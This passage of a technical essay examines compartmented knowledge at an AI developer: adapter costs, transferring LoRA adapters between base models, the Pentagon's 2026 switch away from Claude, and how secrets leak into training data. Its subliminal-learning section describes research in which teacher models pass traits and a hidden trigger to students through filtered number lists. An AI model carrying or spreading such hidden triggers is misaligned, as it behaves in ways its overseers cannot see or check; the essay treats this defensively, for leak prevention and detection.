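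Isolated models cost more to operate. The company can install a security patch once on a shared service, but with four separate networks it has to bring the patch in and install it four times. Round-the-clock staffing is a larger expense. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes just over four employees working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Four networks with separate staff need about 17. Sharing engineers across the networks would reduce that number, but each engineer could then reach every compartment, which would remove one of the main benefits of separate networks.

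This cost hardly depends on how many people use a compartment. The company can reduce it by accepting slower repairs where a delay does little harm. The inference-code assistant may need someone on duty at night because agents use it constantly, but the few people who consult the record of failed designs can probably wait until morning for a repair.

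## What happens to adapters when the base model is replaced

An organisation that serves all its compartments from one base model has to replace every adapter when it replaces the base. An adapter's product BA is a correction to one particular matrix W. A new model has a different matrix, W′, so the old correction may not fit or may change the wrong things.

### Why an adapter fits only one base

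The simplest obstacle is size. If W is 4096 by 4096, so is BA, and it cannot be added to a 5120 by 5120 matrix. The new model may also have more layers, so there is no obvious place to apply a correction made for the old model's twentieth layer.

An adapter can fail on a new base model even when the layer sizes match. Part of each layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a function that acts on each number separately. If we shuffle the rows of W₁ and reorder the columns of W₂ in the same way, the model behaves exactly as before, because each intermediate number is still multiplied by the same weights. But an adapter trained on the old W₁ now changes the wrong rows. Two models trained from different random starting values usually differ by much more than a shuffle.

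If the new base is only a lightly retrained version of the old one, W′ is close to W and the adapter may keep much of its effect. The company can check this by asking the questions it used in training. Otherwise, as *Cross-LoRA* (2025) describes, the adapter's owner has to retrain or discard it when the base model is replaced or withdrawn. Full model variants have the same problem, since their knowledge is in the old model's weights and there is no separate file to move.

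The best available model changes often. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, reported in 2026 that the lead on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader held the lead for about seven weeks. An organisation that always wanted the leading model would therefore need new adapters about seven times a year. Few organisations would switch that often, and a developer that builds only on its own models changes base less often than the industry's lead changes.

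### Retraining from the documents

The most reliable remedy is to train a new adapter on the compartment's own data:

1. The company collects the compartment's current documents, including any written since the last training run and excluding any it has withdrawn.
2. It trains a new adapter on the new frozen base, on machines approved for that compartment.
3. It refits any retriever that chooses between adapters and retrains any Union adapters that cover the compartment.
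4. Someone with the clearance tests what the new adapter recalls, and an auditor checks that it is still distinct from the others.
5. The server switches users to the new adapter, and the company deletes the old one.

Existing experiments, though designed for other purposes, suggest that adapters can be trained successfully on most base models. Fleshman and Van Durme's adapters learned their pages well on all four bases, and Jayaraman and colleagues' adapters recalled slightly more with Mistral than with Llama. Averaging adapters did far more damage on some bases than on others, so a company that combines adapters has to retest the combinations after each upgrade.

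An AI developer can afford the computing. The hypothetical company's base model is ten times as large as the models that Fleshman and Van Durme adapted in at most 900 GPU-hours, so the same job might take about 9,000 GPU-hours. Seven upgrades a year would take 63,000 GPU-hours, or about seven GPUs running all year.

The company also has to keep the documents and find cleared people to handle them. Most developers keep their research files anyway, but a supplier's data may have a deletion date, and an intelligence agency may have to destroy some records after a fixed period. Clearances also limit who can test the adapters. Among the invented company's six holders, only the head of research and one agent may read the reinforcement-learning material, so the head is the only person who can check that adapter's answers. If each adapter took a cleared employee two weeks to retrain and test, upgrading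 four adapters seven times a year would take 56 weeks of work, and the head would have to do at least 14 of them.

### Transfer through synthetic data

Wang (2024), in *Trans-LoRA*, addresses the case in which the original data is out of reach. The example is a cloud company that hosts a client's adapter but may not hold the client's data. A language model writes artificial examples that resemble a small sample of the real ones, and the new adapter trains on those. The invented company could apply the idea to its architecture compartment like this:

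1. It keeps a few real questions about the architecture.
2. A language model writes several thousand more in the same style.
3. The old base model answers them with the old adapter active.
4. The company trains an adapter on the new base to give the same answers.

Wang reports that adapters transferred without loss, and mostly improved, both within and across model families. This is plausible for a skill such as solving a type of problem, because the new base may already be better at the task.

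I expect this transfer to work less well for secrets. The new adapter learns only what the questions cover, so a memo on a failed design is lost if no question asks about it. The transfer also copies the old adapter's mistakes. If the architecture adapter recalled answers as well as Jayaraman and colleagues' Llama adapters did on SimpleQA, it would answer about 550 of 1,000 questions correctly and up to 450 incorrectly, and the new adapter would learn all of those answers as facts.

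The artificial data is as secret as the documents because it states part of the compartment's contents in plain text, which a thief could read without a model. The company therefore has to give it the compartment's label, run the model that writes it on approved machines, and include it in any later deletion. A cloud host that may not store a client's trade secrets can't get around that restriction by storing a file of answers that reveal them.

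Deletion rules further limit when a company can use an old adapter to write new training data. If the company has destroyed a supplier's documents because its contract required it, it should have deleted the adapter too, and using the adapter to write training data would defeat the purpose of the deletion. If the company still has the documents, it can retrain on them directly and get a more accurate result. The method makes most sense for an adapter that holds a skill and whose original data is lost or too awkward to reassemble.

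### Moving the update directly

A third group of methods converts the old adapter by calculation, with no documents and no training. *Cross-LoRA* does this between different families of language models. In outline:

1. It splits the old matrix W and the new matrix W′ into independent directions, ordered by strength, and keeps the strongest.
2. It finds the matrices P and Q that bring the old directions as close as possible to the new ones.
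3. It replaces the old correction BA with (PB)(AQ).

If W is d × k and W′ is d′ × k′, then P is d′ × d and Q is k × k′. The new correction therefore has the same dimensions as W′, and its rank is no higher than the original correction's. *Cross-LoRA* reports strong transfer between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

This method would appeal to an organisation with strict compartments, because nobody has to read a document or generate a new one. But the calculation lines up the two models by the structure of their weights, and a direction may not have the same meaning in both. An approximate match may preserve general abilities, but it seems less likely to preserve an exact learning rate, since a small error in the correction could change the number that the model writes.

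Two related methods move adapters between versions of image generators. Both rely on the strong correlation between corresponding layers in related models. *LoRA-X* (2025) requires an adapter that is restricted from the start to strengthening or weakening features the base model already has. In one example, it carried the BlueFire visual style from one version of Stable Diffusion to another without further training. The restriction to existing features suits a style but probably not a compartment full of new facts.

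ProLoRA, the method in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), transfers an ordinary adapter to a new base model. It splits the adapter's effect into the part that lies along the directions of the old model's weight matrix and the part that lies outside them, then maps each part onto the new model. The paper's motivating case is a move from a large image model to a smaller one distilled from it. An AI developer's next base model might be closely related to the last one or share nothing with it, and in the second case the method has much less similarity to use.

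The company could run an inexpensive test of whether any of this works for its own material by converting the adapter, asking the new model 1,000 questions from the compartment, and comparing the score with the old adapter's. It should also test the new base without an adapter, because a stronger model may guess some answers correctly. A direct conversion would still carry over whatever the old adapter learned from documents the company has since withdrawn.

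### The Pentagon's move away from Claude

The US Defense Department had to change models in 2026 after a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The move took more than seven months, even though no adapters appear to have been involved.

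On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*, the order gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months, until late August, to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and the department made the designation formal in early March. A later Pentagon memo, described in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*, allowed exemptions for critical operations with no workable alternative. It also directed units to prioritize sensitive systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

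Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes what the department stood to lose. Maven used prompts and automated workflows that its builders had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one source expected Palantir to rebuild parts of the software. Developers feared losing the agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data, and some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the lead would change hands between seven and eleven times in that time.

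Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were replacing Claude slowly because they were still building workflows with it, and one federal agency's chief information officer was betting on a settlement before the deadline.

The department missed the August date. On 10 September, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* report that the department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. So by its own account, the department either met the October target or missed it by a few days.

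Other accounts make the exact date uncertain. People familiar with the work told the BBC that the department was still using Claude the week before the announcement, and several said that Claude was embedded in Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's "months ago", though both accounts could be partly right if Maven ran several models at once. Gungor (2026) reports in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* that in June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited a government version of xAI's Grok with speeding up Maven's work in the Iran war. But Stanley was defending an xAI data centre against a lawsuit, so he had a reason to stress Grok's part.

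*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the change had no operational impact. Palantir did much of the work, so he had an interest in saying this. Asked in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael ruled out uses in war and supply-chain activities but did not rule out others, in remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

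As far as is publicly known, Claude had not been trained on classified data, so the department lost prompts, workflows and approvals but no trained knowledge. If each compartment had had an adapter built on Claude, all the adapters would have become useless when the department gave up the model. The department would also have had to retrain and audit them.

Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model. According to Sankar, users can now choose between models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Offering that choice with adapters takes more work, because each compartment needs a separate adapter for each base model. Four compartments on four base models need 16 adapters, and the organisation has to test each one and protect it from theft. A retrieval system can send the same labelled passages to any of the models, and the organisation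 has to rebuild the index only if it replaces the small model that produces the embeddings.

### Staying on the old base or paying to upgrade

An organisation can keep an adapter on its old base model if it controls a copy of that model or the vendor still offers it. How much the organisation loses by waiting to switch to the new base depends on what the adapter is for.

Results on public tests suggest that a strong general model can outperform a specialised one. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT, a model of 50 billion weights trained largely on financial text. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76% and BloombergGPT about 43%. The difference was smaller in medicine. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori,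 Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported that carefully prompted GPT-4 scored 90.2% on a set of medical exam questions, against 86.5% for Google's specially tuned Med-PaLM 2.

These specialised models were about as old as GPT-4, so the results don't measure how fast a fine-tuned model falls behind. The results also concern public knowledge, which a general model can learn from its ordinary training data. A new model can't learn the mixture in an unpublished data recipe that way, however good it is. An old model with the right adapter should therefore still answer questions about such facts better than any new model that has neither an adapter nor the documents.

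A new model with the documents in its input has both the facts and better reasoning. For material that people mostly look up, such as the inference code, the invented company should use retrieval and change the base model whenever it likes. The choice is less clear for its reinforcement-learning adapter, because part of that adapter's value is judgement about training runs. Before paying for a new adapter, the company could test the new base with retrieval against the old model with its adapter on the outcomes of past runs, and retire the adapter if the new base did as well.

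Leaving a single compartment on the old base also causes problems. The server would have to hold two base models of 140 GB each, which would cut the space for conversations and other working data on the company's eight GPUs from 494 GB to 354 GB. Requests for the two bases could no longer share a batch. Adapters on different bases could not work together, since averaging needs matrices that belong to the same base, and SecureLLM's comparison of scores needs the same set of tokens. If the data recipe moved to the new base and the architecture stayed on the old one, the pretraining engineer would again have to question two separate models. The record of failed designs would be easier to leave on the old base because it has few users.

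## How compartmented knowledge gets back into general training data

When a company replaces its base model, it usually trains the new one on newer data, some of which the old model wrote. If the pretraining engineer has used the data recipe's adapter every day for a year, the adapter's answers are now in logs, code and reports across the company. Training the next base model on that material puts parts of the recipe into weights that every user shares.

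### Four routes for one secret

Suppose the secret is that computer code makes up 31% of the pretraining data. The permission table is correct and the server never loads the wrong adapter. The figure can still reach the next base model in four ways:

- **Logged conversations.** The engineer asks the adapter for the share of code, and the server logs the answer. Six months later, another team collects internal conversations to teach the next model how researchers work.
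- **Shared repositories.** The engineer asks the model for a script that estimates how much storage the training data needs. The script sets the code share to 0.31, and the engineer saves it where the whole company can read it. The company trains its models on its own code.
- **Synthetic data.** A team with the right clearance has the model write 100,000 practice problems about planning training runs. Nobody switches off the recipe's adapter, and some of the problems use 31% as a realistic figure.
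- **Distillation.** The company distils the adapted model into a new one, using either its written answers or the probabilities it gives to each possible next token.

All of this can happen without an attacker. Agents make it more likely, because the data-cleaning agent may write hundreds of comments and reports a day with the recipe's adapter loaded.

Once the next base model has learned the share of code, the code-repair agent can ask for that figure and get the right answer with only the inference-code adapter loaded. The proof by Jayaraman and colleagues assumes a clean base model, so its guarantee no longer covers the secret. Under their definition, the answer even counts as a relevant response, because the base model's weights belong to no compartment. Comparing adapters with each other could also miss the leak, so the company should also test the base model with no adapter loaded,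 using each compartment's questions. If the company sells access to the new model, customers can ask it for the figure too.

### How often a model must see a text

Most text in a large training set leaves no detectable trace. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that text appearing fewer than four times in pretraining poses no significant risk of word-for-word extraction. Memorisation also weakens as the rest of the training data grows. *Hubble* (2025) studied this effect, called dilution, by planting texts in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

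However, four is not a safe threshold for every kind of training. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on a million web passages with no duplicates, showing each passage three times. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. The largest Pythia model did so for 0.33% of the passages, Qwen-3 for 3.45% and OLMo-2 for 8.90%. Fine-tuning a company's base model on a modest collection of internal logs is closer to this case than to pretraining on trillions of tokens.

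A model can reproduce text that appeared even once in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined long passages that the model Comma copied without being prompted. In 18% of them, the first 50 tokens occurred only once in the training data. The chance that a model will reproduce any particular text it saw once is probably tiny, not 18%, because training sets contain a huge number of such texts.

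These studies count exact copies, but a competitor wants the figure in any wording. A log, a script and ten reports could each give the code share in different words, so the fact would appear twelve times in the training data without any sentence being repeated. No one has established how many times such a fact must appear before a model can recall it. One mention among trillions of tokens will probably do no harm, but a script that engineers copy into 200 projects might.

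Asking the model is also a weak test of whether it has learned something. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained facts into a small Qwen model one after another. In 54 cases the model later failed every question about an earlier fact, yet a median of 69% of the original increase in that fact's likelihood remained. Someone who compared the probabilities the model assigns to each possible code share might therefore identify 31% as the true share, even if the model never gives it as an answer.

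### Subliminal learning

The obvious precaution is to remove every text that mentions the secret. It assumes that whatever else the adapted model wrote is harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues cast doubt on this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which showed that a model can pass on a trait through text that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely follow themselves:

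1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

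The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and less consistently with open models. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training on 10,000 lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the shared starting point. If student and teacher begin with the same weights, a training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's on any subject also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. In their experiments, the preference for owls did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

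Adapters on the same base meet this condition by design. If the company trained the inference-code adapter on text that the model wrote with the recipe's adapter loaded, teacher and student would share W. They would also share W if the company made its next base by training the current one further, but a base trained from scratch would start from different weights.

### How much the shared base matters

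Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile product of LoRA. It was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt used in training. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt did so in only 12.9% without it. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer with full fine-tuning in a model of 160 million weights, so LoRA is not essential.

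Tang and colleagues also found that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. They trained thousands of students on number lists and counted those that favoured the target animal more than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
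| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named them in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. Each setting had only one run. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary prose, which is closer than number lists to what a company's logs contain. Training the next base model from scratch should therefore greatly reduce the risk but not remove it.

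### From traits to facts

The student could already express a fondness for cats, but it has never seen the code share. Cloud and colleagues' experiments on animal preferences did not test whether facts new to the student can pass to it from the teacher.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, came closer by testing knowledge the student could not already have had. They created a tiny neural network with random weights and trained a teacher to predict its outputs, which took 50,000 examples. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday instructions, from which the researchers removed digits and words related to the task. A student trained on this material explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula.

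This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. Training on the text alone taught the student the format of the answers but nothing useful about the network. Text was enough to improve a skill the student already had, raising its letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 60%. A student from another model family did not improve.

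A teacher model also passed a hidden trigger to its students through number lists. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name, and the students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for other prompts. SudoLM's secret key is also a hidden trigger, so distilling a credential-gated model might copy part of what the key unlocks.

The closest test of separate facts is Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. They had GPT-2 memorise 6,000 random sequences of three numbers, each with one of 1,000 arbitrary labels. No rule connects the items, so the only way to know a label is to have memorised it. A student then trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of the items:

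| Share of items the student saw | Correct labels on the other items |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 65% |

Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The probabilities for some facts evidently contained information about others. But the setting was favourable to the student, which was given probabilities for all 1,000 labels, smoothed to bring out small differences. The items it was given were also of the same kind as the missing ones.

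Borkar and colleagues found much less transfer from teacher to student with natural text. Their teacher model had memorised 1,955 passages that an ordinary model of the student's size had not. The student memorised only 18 of them (0.9%), even though they were all in its own training data. Students trained on text generated by the teacher inherited 2.7 times as many passages as students trained on the teacher's probabilities.

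None of these experiments tests whether a specific secret can pass through ordinary writing that never mentions it. For now, plain copies of secrets in logs and code seem to be the larger danger. Distillation from an adapter's output probabilities deserves more caution than the evidence on natural text alone would suggest.

### Keeping labelled text out

The company can exclude from general training all server output generated with a compartment's adapter loaded or a compartment's document in the prompt. This rule depends on a text's origin, so it also covers output that looks harmless, such as number lists. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) warns that ordinary data inspection would not find a subliminal signal, though it reports early signs that gradient analysis might.

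The rule is easy to apply to logs, because the server records which adapters it used. It is harder to apply to the script in the shared repository. Unless the repository also tracks labels, the label disappears when the engineer pastes the text into a new file. A colleague can also retype the figure from memory. Searching for exact copies isn't enough either. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes earlier evidence that models can complete passages word for word without having trained on those exact passages.

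The company will also be tempted to let some excluded records into general training, because the records of its best researchers and agents at work are probably some of the most useful training data it has. Labels can be raised but never lowered, so they will cover more of these records each month. The company can still use the excluded records to train adapters for people who hold all the clearances on the label.

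### Planted markers

A marker is an invented text that the company puts in one compartment and nowhere else. If it turns up elsewhere, something has leaked. The cheapest use is to search the next model's training data for the marker before training starts. The company can also test the finished model:

1. It writes 100 similar memos about events that never happened.
2. It picks one at random for the data recipe's compartment and locks the other 99 away.
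3. After training the new base, it measures how probable the model finds each memo.
4. If the planted memo comes first, the result would have had a 1% chance of happening by luck.

The 99 unused memos matter because a model may assign a text high probability for reasons other than having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) makes the same point about copied text, which is evidence of memorisation only if its probability exceeds a threshold set using comparable text from outside the training data.

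Believable invented documents may work better as markers than the random strings security staff often use. *FictionalQA* (2025) contrasts invented documents written in an ordinary style with random strings, and reports that models quickly learn the documents. The models could complete almost none of the documents they hadn't trained on. The invented memo should concern something unimportant, such as a meeting that never took place. Otherwise, the recipe's adapter may give the engineer false information about the recipe.

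Failing to detect a marker in the base model is weak evidence that the secret didn't leak. The engineer's script contains the real code share but no part of the memo, so the secret could reach the base model without the marker. A marker that appears only once in the training data may also have too small an effect to measure.

### Tracing a text to its compartment

Adapters can help to find leaked text that has lost its label. SecureLLM, the system by Alabdulkareem and colleagues, includes a test that measures a text's perplexity with and without a compartment's adapter and computes

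perplexity with the adapter / perplexity of the base model alone

A low ratio suggests that the text came from that compartment. They tested this on their three invented databases and on fan fiction about Harry Potter, Marvel and DC Comics, treating each fictional world as a compartment. The table gives the range of AUCs across the three compartments.

| Method | Databases | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
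| SecureLLM's perplexity ratio | 98.1–100% | 100% |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 79.8–91.5% | 63.7–82.2% |
| Deep-SVDD, a neural anomaly detector | 92.0–95.3% | 15.5–48.0% |

Identifying which compartment a text came from is harder than detecting a leak, because a text may combine several compartments. SecureLLM trained an additional classifier on labelled examples, and it picked the correct one of seven possible combinations for 97% of the database texts and 75% of the fan fiction. It almost never recognised stories that mixed all three fictional worlds, with an F1 score of 0.05 out of 1.

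The high AUCs come from compartments with very different subjects. The invented company's architecture and inference code overlap, so a harmless comment about the server might get a low ratio from both adapters. The fan-fiction test also used stretches of 128 tokens, whereas "code_share = 0.31" is only a few tokens long. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of 100 million documents, staff would also have a million false alarms to check.

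Running the test requires all four adapters on one machine, and only the head of research is cleared for all of them. The company also has to keep an old base model that never learned the secrets. A contaminated base would already predict the leaked text well, so the ratio would rise towards 1 and the test would miss the leak.

### Developers' published terms

When an organisation uses an outside developer's model, the risk also depends on what the developer is allowed to do with the organisation's data. OpenAI has published parts of its agreement with the Department of War that cover surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions. Those parts contain nothing about training on the department's data, although the full contract may. Fortune reports that data from ChatGPT Mil, which is unclassified, is not used for training.

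A promise not to train "the model" on a customer's data could fail to cover other models trained on that data. For example, if a developer trained a safety classifier on the customer's conversations, its weights could retain some of their content. A contract should therefore cover classifiers, synthetic data and distilled models as well as the main model.

The invented company is both the developer and the customer, so it has no outside contract to rely on. It needs an internal rule with the same coverage. Someone outside the team that builds the next base model should decide on exceptions, because that team has the most to gain from the excluded data.
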